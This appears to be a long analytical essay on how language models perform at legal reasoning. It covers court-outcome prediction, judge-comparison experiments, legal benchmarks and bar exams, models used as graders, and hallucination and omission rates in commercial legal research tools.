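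In April 2025 the Strasbourg court found no violation. It reasoned that publishers and regulators check books before prisoners receive them but nobody checks printouts, so members of an organisation could hide messages to each other in a thick bundle. Inspecting every bundle could overwhelm prison staff. Prisoners also had other ways to get reading material, and the Turkish Constitutional Court had already weighed these points carefully in an earlier case about photocopies.

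GPT-5.4 predicted a violation under all three prompts. It argued that the prison had banned all printouts without looking at what these ones contained. The argument reads like a competent brief for Tergek. With the expert's prompt, the model also wrote that the facts "strongly" supported finding the interference unlawful. It should then have stopped and predicted a violation on that ground, but it went on to the next step without deciding whether the interference was lawful. The court had accepted that it was lawful because neither side disputed it, information the model did not have.

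Raina and colleagues attribute the model's failure on proportion to a lack of tacit knowledge, because the judges understood that a prison needs a workable system and the model did not. But the model's input included this point, quoting the Constitutional Court's view that inspecting photocopies would place "an unreasonable burden" on prisons. None of the three answers mentions this, and an advocate who ignored the other side's best argument would do badly in court. The answers criticise the Constitutional Court for dismissing Tergek's complaint merely by citing its earlier decision, but they never address what that decision held.

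GPT-5.4 also misused a precedent. The Strasbourg court cited *Animal Defenders International v. United Kingdom* for the point that a general rule can be more practical than examining each case. The model cited the same decision, by its number, as authority against blanket restrictions. This kind of hallucination is harder to catch than an invented case. The study's automatic checks confirmed that every paragraph number the model cited was real, but they did not check whether it had interpreted the precedents correctly.

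### Can a model grade the reasoning?

The three model graders were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They ranked the prompts in the same order as the students did, with the prompt that gave the expert's steps first and the prompt that gave no method last. But their scores for individual answers matched the students' scores poorly. The correlation between each model's comprehensiveness scores and the students' average was between 0.16 and 0.33, where 1 would mean an identical ranking and 0 no relation. The models' scores matched one another much better, and Raina and colleagues conclude that the models share a scoring pattern of their own and cannot replace human graders.

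The students' scores are an unreliable standard for judging the models, though. Their comprehensiveness scores fell within a point of each other 87 percent of the time, but because nearly all the scores were 4s and 5s, chance alone would produce almost that much agreement. On a scale that corrects for this, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the students' agreement was 0.09 and the models' 0.41. The students differed so much about which answers were better that no grader could track their average closely. This is good reason not to trust a model's score for a single answer, and some reason not to trust one student's.

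Models seem to have difficulty finding violations outside this court's case law too. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) tested three leading models on invented scenarios about the right to water. Their overall accuracy was roughly 50 to 57 percent, and on questions with fixed answers they did worst at detecting that someone had breached an obligation.

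### Giving a model the judges' case

Researchers can also study legal reasoning by having a model decide a case instead of predicting someone else's decision. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) did this with an appeal that 31 US federal judges had already decided in an experiment by the legal scholars Spamann and Klöhn.

The appeal came from the international war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A general had sent support to an allied army that had committed atrocities against civilians. The legal question was whether a conviction for aiding the crimes required that he had directed his help specifically towards them. Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent and the defendant. Half of the judges received a precedent that did not require specific direction, which favoured upholding the conviction, and the other half received one that did, which favoured reversing it. The defendant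 was either a remorseful Croat who had gone on to help lead a reconciliation commission or an unrepentant Serb who ridiculed the tribunal. His character after the war had no obvious legal relevance, although a judge might have taken remorse as a clue to his intent.

Posner and Saran gave the same materials to GPT-4o, OpenAI's newest model when they began. The trial judgment was far too long for it, so it worked from its own summaries of the judgment and the precedent. They ran each of the four versions 25 times. The journal version (Posner and Saran 2026) compares the results with those of the judges and 91 law students. The percentages below are calculated from the differences it reports.

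| Precedent points to | Defendant | GPT-4o upheld | Judges upheld | Students upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upholding | sympathetic | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Upholding | unsympathetic | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Reversing | sympathetic | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Reversing | unsympathetic | 72% | 88% | 61% |

Sympathy made a large difference to the judges and almost none to GPT-4o or the students. Posner and Saran call the model a formalist, meaning that it follows the legal materials and disregards everything else. The table only partly supports this. GPT-4o upheld 98 percent of convictions when the precedent favoured upholding them and 76 percent when it favoured reversal, a statistically significant drop that still left most convictions in place. The precedent was persuasive rather than binding, so this was not necessarily an error. Posner and Saran suggest that the model may tend to affirm lower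 courts' decisions. The students responded to precedent more strongly than GPT-4o did.

The judges' results are a weak benchmark, because each percentage is based on only about eight people. As a group they upheld more often when the precedent favored reversal. Nobody has explained this, and it may be noise. The judges had an hour at most, and three of the roughly eight who ticked "reverse" did so by mistake, after writing reasons for upholding, whereas GPT-4o's reasons always matched its decision.

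Posner and Saran also asked GPT-4o to predict how many of 25 federal judges would uphold the conviction. It answered 18 for three versions of the case and 17 for the fourth. Its predictions barely varied, although precedent had affected its decisions when it was asked to decide the appeal itself. Appeal courts usually affirm, and Posner and Saran think the model may have been relying on that.

### A car crash in Kansas

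In a follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) used a more ordinary dispute that Klerman and Spamann had earlier put to 61 federal judges. A passenger is severely injured in a crash while her friend is driving, and a court values her pain and suffering and similar losses at $750,000. Nebraska law lets her recover all of it, but Kansas law, as the experiment presented it, caps such damages at $250,000. The crash happens in one of these states, and both friends live in the other. A judge hearing the case in Wyoming must apply the law of the state where the crash happened, while a judge in South Dakota must apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the experimenters took to be the friends' home state.

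GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro each chose the law that the experimenters counted as correct in all 200 runs. The judges did so 52 percent of the time. Sympathy had no significant effect on the models or the judges, but the judges seem to have disliked the cap. They applied it in 31 percent of cases, while the law called for it in 46 percent. They did not always follow even Wyoming's plain rule. When it required a cap on a sympathetic passenger's damages, only a third of the judges applied it, though this group was again only a handful of people.

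Posner and Saran doubt that all of the judges' departures were mistakes. The South Dakota test lists several connections to weigh, including the place of injury, and one judge gave a reasoned argument that the links to Kansas outweighed a shared home in Nebraska. If that reading is permissible, GPT-5's perfect score in the South Dakota cases measures only its agreement with the experimenters. The Wyoming cases have clearer answers, so the model's advantage there is harder to dispute.

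### What a correct prediction shows

One of the weaker models in the follow-up, GPT-4.1, was right exactly half the time. It got every South Dakota case right and every Wyoming case wrong, apparently because it always chose the friends' home state, whatever law the court had to apply. A test using only South Dakota cases would have shown perfect accuracy. The experimenters found the error because they changed the governing rule and kept the rest of the story similar.

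That kind of test gives better evidence of reasoning than a count of correct results on past cases. Changing a fact should change the answer if the fact matters legally and leave it the same if not. GPT-5 met both conditions in the car crash scenario. Nobody has yet run this kind of test on the Strasbourg cases. One could, for instance, change the facts of Tergek's case to involve a single printed page that a guard could check in a minute, and see whether a model treats the burden on the prison differently.

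Written reasons need the same scrutiny. None of the judges in the war crimes experiment mentioned sympathy, although it appears to have influenced them. GPT-4o's reasons could be misleading too. When Posner and Saran told it that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take sympathy into account, the defendant's character still didn't affect its decisions, and precedent no longer had a detectable effect either. Yet 89 percent of its opinions still cited precedent. In an April 2026 lecture, Posner described this gap between a model's stated reasons and whatever drives its decisions as one obstacle to replacing judges, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

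A forecast can be valuable without reasons. An applicant deciding whether to accept a settlement, or a lawyer choosing which of fifty complaints to take on, mainly needs forecasts for undecided cases that are more accurate than the base rate, but someone writing the complaint needs the arguments. A lawyer for another prisoner whose post has been withheld would find a correct forecast of "no violation" in *Tergek* less useful than an answer that got the outcome wrong but addressed the burden of inspection, because the lawyer will have to persuade the court on that point in the next application.

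## Exams and short legal questions: LegalBench, the bar exam and a blind comparison with law professors

The Strasbourg experiments gave models thousands of words of facts from real disputes. Most tests of legal AI are much smaller, using a contract clause, a student's question or an exam problem that supplies every fact the answer needs. Current models do very well on these tests, in one comparison better than nearly all the law professors who took part. What these results show about legal reasoning depends on what the questions require and who marks the answers.

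### From LexGLUE to LegalBench

LexGLUE, a benchmark from 2021, mainly tested classification. According to Hu and colleagues, it combined seven existing English datasets with about 235,000 examples in total. Its tasks included identifying which articles of the European Convention a state had breached, labelling contract provisions by type, and picking out potentially unfair terms on websites. The score was F1, which combines precision and recall. Micro-F1 pools all the decisions, so common labels dominate it. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for each label, so a rare type of clause counts as much as a common one. LexGLUE suited the models of its day, which developers had to train separately for each task on a large set of labelled examples.

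Large language models can attempt a new task from an instruction and a few examples in the prompt. *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) tests them this way. Forty lawyers and computer scientists assembled its 162 tasks from 36 collections and sorted them into six kinds of reasoning. The first four follow the order in which American law students learn to analyse a problem.

| Kind of reasoning | Tasks | What the model does |
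|---|---|---|
| Issue-spotting | 17 | Decides, for example, whether a post on a legal advice forum concerns welfare benefits |
| Rule-recall | 5 | States a rule, or says whether it exists in a given place |
| Rule-application | 12 | Explains how a rule leads to an outcome |
| Rule-conclusion | the same 12 | Gives the outcome under a rule |
| Interpretation | 118 | Answers a question about a contract, policy or statute |
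| Rhetorical understanding | 10 | Identifies what a passage of legal argument is doing |

An interpretation task about audit rights is among the easier ones. The model sees a clause that gives one company "the right at all times to access the information system" and to retrieve its files. It must say whether this lets the company inspect the other side's books, records or premises. The answer is yes, and the model has to do little more than recognise one kind of inspection.

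The harder tasks include a set on diversity jurisdiction. A US federal court can hear a dispute under state law if no plaintiff is from the same state as any defendant and more than $75,000 is at stake. The most complex version has two plaintiffs, two defendants and two claims against each defendant. Suppose Ana from Ohio and Ben from Iowa sue Carl from Texas on claims of $50,000 and $40,000, and Dee from Iowa on claims of $60,000 and $30,000. The claims against each defendant total $90,000, which is enough, but Ben and Dee are both from Iowa, so the answer is no. The model has to compare four pairs of people and add up the claims against each defendant, but it only has to answer yes or no.

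Of LegalBench's 162 tasks, 155 (96 percent) are classification in form. The model chooses between two answers in 112 tasks, picks from multiple-choice options in 35, and assigns one or more of several labels in 8. Only 7 tasks call for free text. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on continued training of frontier models, likewise describes the benchmark's format as "primarily classification". Guha and colleagues also simplified some of the older material. CUAD, a collection of labelled contracts, originally required a system to find the relevant passages in a long document. In LegalBench the model only has to classify a single clause as being of a certain type or not.

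A yes-or-no question can take several steps of reasoning, as Ana and Ben's case does, but a correct answer doesn't show that the model took them. The rule-application tasks therefore require an explanation, which markers check for errors and analysis using an answer guide. In one item, Alice sells Bob her bicycle, and the model must say whether the contract falls under the Uniform Commercial Code, which covers sales of goods, or under the general law of contract. An answer that names the Code is correct, but it contains analysis only if it points out that a bicycle is a good.

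Guha and colleagues left out every question on which "reasonable minds may differ". They also used only short texts, mostly on American law, and tested each step of reasoning separately. In the mouldy flat example, LegalBench could test whether a model recognises the landlord's duty to repair, but not whether it can argue that mould on a sound wall is a breach.

Scores on LegalBench have almost stopped rising. On Vals AI's *LegalBench* leaderboard of 1 October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was first with 88.56 percent, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 88.51 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 88.30. GPT-5, from August 2025, had 86.02 percent, and a March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro had 84.32, only about four points below the best score. Gemini 3 Flash came within two points of Claude Fable 5 at a twentieth of the price for input text. The benchmark can still be used to identify a weak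 model, but it is little help in judging which of the leading ones reasons best. The remaining errors may come from hard questions or from mistakes in the answer key, and the overall percentage doesn't show how many come from each.

### GPT-4's percentile on the bar exam

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that the model had passed a simulated Uniform Bar Exam with a score around the top 10 percent of test-takers. Many American states use this exam to license lawyers. It combines 200 multiple-choice questions with essays and practical writing tasks. GPT-4 scored about 297 out of 400, enough to pass in every state that uses the exam.

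Eric Martínez's re-analysis, published in *Artificial Intelligence and Law* in 2024, found that GPT-4's 90th-percentile ranking seemed to be based on a comparison with people who took the exam in Illinois in February. Many of them had failed the previous July, and repeat takers score much lower than candidates overall. Martínez kept GPT-4's score and changed the comparison group.

| Compared with | Whole exam | Essays |
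|---|---|---|
| February test-takers in Illinois | about 90th percentile | – |
| July test-takers in Illinois | below 69th | about 48th |
| First-time test-takers | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| People who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

The last row is the closest to a comparison with lawyers, and in it GPT-4 was average overall and poor at essays. The essay marks were also uncertain, because the researchers who ran the test marked the essays themselves against good sample answers, rather than using trained bar examiners.

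GPT-4 still passed the exam. Kapoor and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions. This applies equally to higher scores, and scores have risen a great deal since. In April 2026 researchers reported perfect AI scores on the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The LSAT tests close reading and logical argument and requires no knowledge of law. A perfect score is good evidence that a model can work out what follows from a short passage, as lawyers constantly must, but the test supplies the passage and the possible answers.

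### Sixteen professors judge each other and two models

Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026), in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, used no answer key. They invited all sixty professors who had recently taught contract law from a particular casebook, the standard kind of American law textbook. Sixteen professors from fourteen US law schools took part. Each wrote eight questions of the kind first-year students ask after class, and the research team picked forty, ten in each of four categories: cases and statutes, doctrine, hypotheticals and policy.

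In one hypothetical, a man offers $10,000 to the winner of a swimming race to Alcatraz. When the swimmers are halfway there, he announces through a bullhorn that he revokes the offer. Under the usual modern American rule, the winner can still claim the prize, because an offer of this kind becomes irrevocable once someone has begun to perform. A less settled question starts from a real case in which a roofing company accepted a job by hiring workers and loading its trucks. The student asks whether the court would have decided the same way if the company had only listed the materials it needed, which depends on why the loaded trucks mattered.

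Each professor then answered ten questions written by colleagues. The researchers asked them to spend no more than three minutes on each and to avoid doing research. Two AI systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered all forty questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro was a leading model when the professors judged the answers in August 2025. NotebookLM, a Google product that largely runs on the same model, could retrieve passages from the casebook. The researchers told both systems to write about as much as the professors had, ideally around 90 words per answer.

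Finally, the professors judged pairs of anonymous answers, never including their own. For each pair, they chose the answer they would rather give a student, with no ties allowed, and they could flag either answer as bad enough to harm the student's learning. They made 2,918 comparisons.

| Author of the answers | Preferred, AI against professor | Flagged as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 3.4% |
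| NotebookLM | 74.8% | 3.6% |
| Professors, average | 24.7% | 12.1% |
| Professors, lowest to highest | 3.0% to 51.2% | 1.0% to 39.8% |

Every professor preferred the AI answers overall, and even the least enthusiastic chose them 56 percent of the time. The professors chose Gemini's answers in 74 percent of comparisons on hypotheticals and 77 percent on questions about cases and statutes.

Win rates can mislead when contestants face different opponents, so Salinas and colleagues also used a Bradley–Terry model, which works much like a chess rating. It estimates a strength for each contestant, and the probability that one with strength a beats one with strength b is 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)). Contestants of equal strength each have a 50 percent chance of winning, and a lead of 1.1 raises the stronger one's chance to 75 percent. Gemini had the highest estimated strength, followed by the best professor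 and then NotebookLM.

It is unlikely that the professors chose the AI's answers simply because they preferred polished prose. Longer answers won more often, but length and six other features of the writing, such as structure and confidence of tone, accounted for only part of the AI's lead. Answers that scored higher on a standard readability formula did worse. These measures are crude, so they probably missed some of the effect of style.

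Salinas and colleagues also think that the judges were applying a shared professional standard. When two professors judged the same pair of answers, one from Gemini and one from another professor, they agreed about 77 percent of the time on policy questions and 65 percent on hypotheticals. Two judges who each independently chose the AI answer three times in four would agree 62.5 percent of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). The evidence for a shared standard is therefore reasonable for policy questions but thin for hypotheticals, the category closest to legal reasoning.

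The questions were also more settled than the study's emphasis on judgment suggests. The question writers labelled 24 of the 40 as having a clear answer, 7 as depending on a vague standard, and 3 as lacking a clear rule or precedent. Only two contained a false premise, too few to test for sycophancy. The AI did about equally well under every label, but the groups are too small to support much of a conclusion.

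Whether the comparison was fair depends on its purpose. The three-minute limit is realistic for tutoring, because students often get hurried answers from busy professors. But it makes the comparison a poor test of whether Gemini knows contract law better than the professors do. Haste probably also contributed to the high rate of answers flagged as harmful, although only 14 of the professors' 153 answers concerned a topic that the writer didn't teach or had to look up, and excluding those barely changed the results.

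To cover newer systems, the researchers had another model, Llama-4 Maverick, judge the answers, after checking that its judgments matched those of the majority of professors about as well as the most typical professor's did. It ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first and GPT-5.4 second, placed every AI system above the professors' average, and put Gemini 3.1 Pro below the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. In both rankings, the systems that could consult the casebook did worse than plain Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model probably did well enough on first-year contract law without the casebook, and long extracts may have been a distraction. This explanation doesn't extend to questions that require up-to-date sources.

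The study did not measure whether students learned more from the AI answers. According to Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*, Julian Nyarko, who led the project, does not call for wholesale adoption of AI tutors but thinks blanket scepticism may be just as unwarranted. A blog post, *The Uncomfortable Lesson of “Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers”*, argues that a model that reliably gives the profession's standard answer is good for clearing up confusion, but that if every student relies on it, they may hear less of the disagreement through which law develops. The post also notes that a professor can ask a follow-up question to find out what the student has misunderstood. Every exchange in this study ended after one short answer.

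### Exams that require long answers

European law exams demand much more writing. *LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2026) contains 7,537 questions in English and German from 340 exams in 116 courses at the University of Zurich. Some are multiple-choice, and others require a full written analysis. On the written questions, GPT-5 had the highest average, 70 out of 100, and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 67. Models did better on international law and general legal questions than on Swiss law.

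The multiple-choice results show how much the format can help. When researchers added more wrong options to the same questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 69 percent with four options to 36 percent with 32. Guessing explains some of the drop, since a blind guess succeeds 25 percent of the time with four options and 3 percent with 32. But a model that had fully worked out the answers would not lose about half its marks because the list got longer. Gemini had evidently been getting some questions right by eliminating weak options, and a client's problem doesn't come with a list of options.

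*Darwin-180B-RSI lidera benchmarks legales sin estudiar leyes* (Blanco, 2026) reports a more recent LEXam result, in which a Korean company's model with no training on legal data scored 68.94 against GPT-5's 62.65. The GPT-5 figure is its multiple-choice score, so the new record apparently doesn't cover written analysis.

*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve systems on the form of reasoning that German law exams require. The student names the legal condition to be tested, defines it, applies the definition to the facts, and only then concludes. Theft, for example, requires a movable "thing". If someone takes a bicycle, the student defines a thing as a physical object, observes that a bicycle is one, and moves on to the next condition. If someone taps a neighbour's electricity, applying the definition is the hard step, because the student must decide whether electricity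 is a physical object. In the 1890s Germany's highest court held that electricity was not a thing, and parliament had to create a new offence.

BenGER includes 581 published practice cases and 15 new ones. People also solved the new cases, with two hours for each. Most were law students, and the rest were trainee lawyers, recent graduates and a few people with no legal training. For some cases they could use only books, databases and the internet, and for others they could also use any AI model. A smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, marked every answer out of 100, with 50 needed to pass. About 30 percent of candidates fail Germany's first state examination, so the pass mark is less lenient than it sounds.

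| Who solved the case | New cases: score | Passed | Published cases: score | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.3 | 93% | 58.7 | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.3 | 93% | 61.8 | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.6 | 100% | 60.4 | 78% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 56.1 | 67% | 50.1 | 45% |
| Llama-4 | 37.8 | 20% | 36.1 | 4% |
| People without AI | 50.0 | 52% | – | – |
| People with AI | 65.7 | 88% | – | – |

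AI raised people's scores by almost 16 points, and the improvement also appeared among the 23 participants who worked both with and without it. But people with AI scored no better than the three leading models did alone, and a statistical test ruled out a difference of more than five points in either direction. Experienced lawyers might have added more, and people might also add more in tasks that require gathering the facts or producing a finished document for a client.

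When the leading models failed, they typically wrote more than 2,000 words but earned no more than half marks for applying the law to the facts and for depth on the main problems. Weaker models more often wrote a well-organised analysis of the wrong legal provision. Occasionally a system misapplied the law but reached the right result, or reasoned soundly and then stated the opposite conclusion.

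### Can models mark the answers?

Graders disagree widely about what mark a legal answer deserves. Nagl and colleagues cite an experiment in which 23 graders marked the same 15 German exams. The highest and lowest marks for an answer were on average 6.5 points apart on an 18-point scale, enough to turn a fail into a comfortable pass. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on marking legal answers, describes 17 American professors who graded the same essays without a marking guide. A single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, where 1 would mean perfect agreement with the others.

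A model grader can look good by that standard. For LEXam, three Swiss-trained lawyers gave 50 answers marks out of 10, and their marks differed by about two points on average. The marks from a panel of three models were usually closer to the average of two lawyers' marks than the third lawyer's were. The marks from BenGER's grader also correlated fairly well with human grades (0.76) on answers written by people. That is far better than the model graders did in the Strasbourg study, perhaps because the BenGER answers varied more in quality.

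The correlation between the marker's grades and the human reviewers' fell to 0.64 on AI-written answers. Nagl and colleagues also tested whether the marker could replace one of their five human reviewers. It matched or beat three of the five on human-written answers, but none on AI-written ones. Five other models showed a similar drop when used as markers. The samples were small, but the drop matters because BenGER ranks systems entirely on AI-written answers. The order of the three leading models is therefore not very reliable. The gap of about 30 points between Claude Opus 4.7 and Llama-4 is much too large to come from marking errors, and all six marking models ranked the systems in nearly the same order.

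Some models mark too generously. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o gave AI answers to the exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal far higher scores than the human examiners did, mainly for their use of legal provisions and their logical flow. GPT-4o was also the most lenient of four markers in the LEXam research.

### Leaked questions and missing facts

A model may also have seen the questions before. Much of LegalBench comes from datasets that were already public, and its own tasks have been online since 2023. The published cases in BenGER appeared in a student law journal with full solutions, and Nagl and colleagues did not check whether the models had memorised any. The leading models scored higher on the new, unpublished cases, but this doesn't rule out leakage, because the published set includes harder problems from the state examinations.

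The professors' questions in the Stanford study were newly written, so a model couldn't simply copy the answers, but it may have seen similar problems. The question about a race to Alcatraz closely resembles a puzzle that American law teachers have used since 1916, in which someone offers $100 for walking across the Brooklyn Bridge and revokes the offer when the walker is halfway. A model trained on a century of discussion of that puzzle doesn't have to work out the swimmers' rights from first principles. Recognising a familiar problem in new facts is a legitimate skill that law students learn and lawyers use in their work, but success on a hypothetical like this one is weak evidence of how a model would handle a problem that nobody has written about.

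These tests also supply the facts, so they can't show whether a model would notice a missing one, like the tenant's unmentioned plaster. A newer benchmark, SG-LegalClarify, tests 19 models on 1,860 scenarios under Singapore law, including whether they recognise that information is missing (Sehwag, 2026, *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark*).

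## Legal research tools: how often they find the law and how often they invent it

Unlike most exam candidates, a practicing lawyer has to find the law, check that it still applies, and be able to show a judge where it came from. To help with this, commercial research tools connect a model to a database of cases and statutes. Their sellers have promised that the database stops the model from inventing things, but independent tests have found that it only makes invention less frequent. Newer tests suggest that the tools now leave out relevant law more often than they invent things.

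### From a question to an answer with citations

Suppose the tenant's lawyer asks a research tool whether a council must deal with mould when the walls behind it are sound. A typical tool works in four steps.

1. It searches a database for documents that resemble the question. A simple search matches words. Many tools also turn each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning, so that a question about mould can match a judgment about condensation.
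2. It ranks the results and keeps the best few.
3. It extracts passages from those documents and puts them in the model's prompt with the question.
4. The model writes an answer, with citations that link to the documents.

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested products from the two companies that dominate American legal research, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw, and found that things can go wrong at every step. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal trials, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated term that sounds similar. When asked whether a court should dismiss a wrongful death suit over a plane crash, Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI needed to identify the real issue, negligence, before it could search well. Instead, it retrieved material on motions to dismiss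 in bankruptcy and patent cases.

Ranking by similarity causes a different problem, because a document can closely match the question but have no authority. It may come from the wrong state, or a higher court may have overruled it. Lexis+ AI described a California rule on searching cars as good law and cited *People v. Lopez*, the decision that had overturned the rule. A court has to discuss a rule to overturn it, so its decision will tend to closely match questions about that rule.

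Users cannot see exactly which passages reach the model. When an answer on bankruptcy deadlines cited a case about tax deadlines, Magesh and colleagues could not tell whether the excerpt had left out something essential or the model had failed to use it.

The model may misread a passage even when it has the right one. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research cited *Robers v. United States* for the claim that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has got back part of the loan money, but the Supreme Court held the opposite in that case. In another answer, the tool presented a defendant's statement about players' intellectual property as the court's own, when the court had only reported it. Some of Westlaw's answers also relied on overruled cases without citing them. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool added citations after writing the text and suppressed any case flagged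 as bad law. If so, a lawyer would have no citation to check for the claims most likely to be false.

### Invented, misused and missing cases

A research tool could give the tenant's lawyer a made-up Court of Appeal decision about mould. This kind of error has brought lawyers fines and public embarrassment, but it is the easiest to catch, because a search for the case finds nothing.

The tool could instead cite *Quick* as authority that condensation on a sound wall breaches a duty to repair. The case is real and the link works, so the lawyer will discover the mistake only by reading the judgment. Or the tool could describe *Quick* accurately but leave out *Welsh*, the decision on "good condition" that the tenant needs. Every sentence in that answer could be true and every citation valid, so checking them would not reveal the omission.

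Advertising has blurred these differences. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which was true only in that the links opened real documents. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, it returned *Luther v. Locke*, a real but obscure decision by a different judge. The search may have picked out the case because of the plaintiff's name.

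Magesh and colleagues therefore used a broader definition. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained anything false or cited a source that did not support the claim. They classed refusals, and correct answers without citations for their main claims, as incomplete. An answer was accurate if it was correct and properly supported, even if it addressed only part of the question. Their hallucination rate includes invented and misused cases but not relevant cases that the tool failed to cite.

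### 202 questions in the spring of 2024

The study, published in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* in 2025, used 202 questions. The researchers registered them publicly before testing so that they could not pick the ones that made the tools look bad. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation. Seventy had answers that depended on the place or date, such as points on which federal appeal courts disagree. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. People with legal training graded every answer by hand.

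| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

Lexis+ AI, Westlaw and Ask Practical Law AI all hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without a database. Ask Practical Law AI's rate is misleadingly low because the tool searched only Thomson Reuters's own practice guides and often gave no usable answer. Excluding incomplete answers, nearly half of its responses contained a hallucination. Westlaw's rate was high partly because its answers were longer, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which left more room for errors.

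The tools also hallucinated for different reasons. Poor search contributed to 47 percent of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and 20 percent of Westlaw's, while errors of reasoning contributed to 28 percent of Lexis+ AI's and 61 percent of Westlaw's. Westlaw's tool often found suitable documents but misread them. Sycophancy was rare. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's tool usually corrected false premises in questions, and Ask Practical Law AI mostly declined to answer such questions.

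The test questions were deliberately difficult, so these rates cannot be used to estimate how often a lawyer's ordinary query will go wrong. The results are also old, since the tests ran from March to May 2024. Westlaw's tool appears to have been using GPT-4 at the time, and LexisNexis released a new version of its product soon afterwards. Even so, the figures disproved the claim that retrieval had eliminated hallucination.

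Nobody has published a repeat of the test on the current versions, partly because access to the tools is limited. Thomson Reuters turned down three requests to test Westlaw's tool and agreed only after the first results came out. Stanford HAI's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem* (2026) describes a wider shortage of information about how often legal AI products fail, and attributes it to the cost of testing, the confidentiality of legal data and the incentives of testers.

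### Surveys that have to find every law

Omissions are easiest to measure when the correct answer is a complete list. Lawyers often need a survey of which states have a particular rule, and Westlaw and LexisNexis both sell AI tools that they say can produce one in minutes. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested these tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance, such as whether a state lets people keep their benefits while starting a business. The answer key was a 200-page comparison that lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend about six months compiling each year.

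They also tested STARA, a research system from Stanford that some of them had helped to build. STARA splits a legal code into its separate provisions and attaches to each one the definitions, cross-references and parent sections needed to understand it. A model then judges the provisions one by one. This is slower than giving a model only the top few search results, but no provision is left out for ranking too low in a search. The operator can save money by first filtering the code by keyword, at some risk of missing relevant provisions.

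| Tool | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| STARA, after correcting the answer key | 92% | 94% | 89% |

Of the two commercial tools, Lexis+ AI missed about seven in ten of the laws it should have found, while Westlaw AI missed few, but half of its positive answers were wrong. Westlaw AI wrongly said that 20 states can deduct overpaid food stamps from unemployment benefits, often because it had found a law on deducting child support. Lexis+ AI also changed 12 of 24 answers when asked about three states at a time instead of all fifty.

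The comparison somewhat favors STARA. Westlaw AI limits questions to 300 characters, so the researchers had to cut most of the background from theirs. They also rechecked all of STARA's apparent false positives against the statutes but not all of the commercial tools', so only STARA's uncorrected score of 83 percent is comparable with the other tools' scores. In a smaller check on three questions, 5 of Westlaw AI's 47 disputed findings turned out to be right, compared with 7 of STARA's 9, which suggests that a full check would not have helped Westlaw AI much.

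The recheck also exposed errors in the answer key. Of STARA's 181 apparent false positives, 135 were real provisions that the government's lawyers had missed, including nine in Michigan.

These survey tools are not the products from the 2024 test, so the results cannot show whether Westlaw or LexisNexis has improved. In a small check in August 2026, Ho and Martin (2026, *An AI Playground for the Courts*) asked Westlaw's survey tool to compare several states' laws on open government meetings. For Pennsylvania it analysed a law on municipal pensions, and for Tennessee it gave no answer. Claude Fable 5, a general-purpose model, also made mistakes but was more complete and accurate than Westlaw's tool on at least seven of ten states. Daniel Ho co-authored all three Stanford studies, so evidence from an unconnected team would be welcome.

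### Justice Breyer's appendix and 88,800 comments

Ho and Martin also report a test against a survey of federal offices by Supreme Court Justice Stephen Breyer. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010), the Court struck down a rule that made it unusually hard to dismiss the board's members. Breyer dissented and, to show how many other officials the ruling might affect, attached a 43-page appendix of federal offices whose holders the government could remove only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty.

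Compiling the appendix meant searching a code of more than 60,000 pages, which Ho and Martin think probably took Breyer's chambers several days. STARA did the same task in under an hour. It recovered 93 percent of the protected officials and found at least eight more who plausibly met Breyer's criteria. One was the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, whose protection dated from 2008. The Supreme Court struck down that protection about a decade later, in *Collins v. Yellen*, so the director was the kind of official the appendix was meant to identify.

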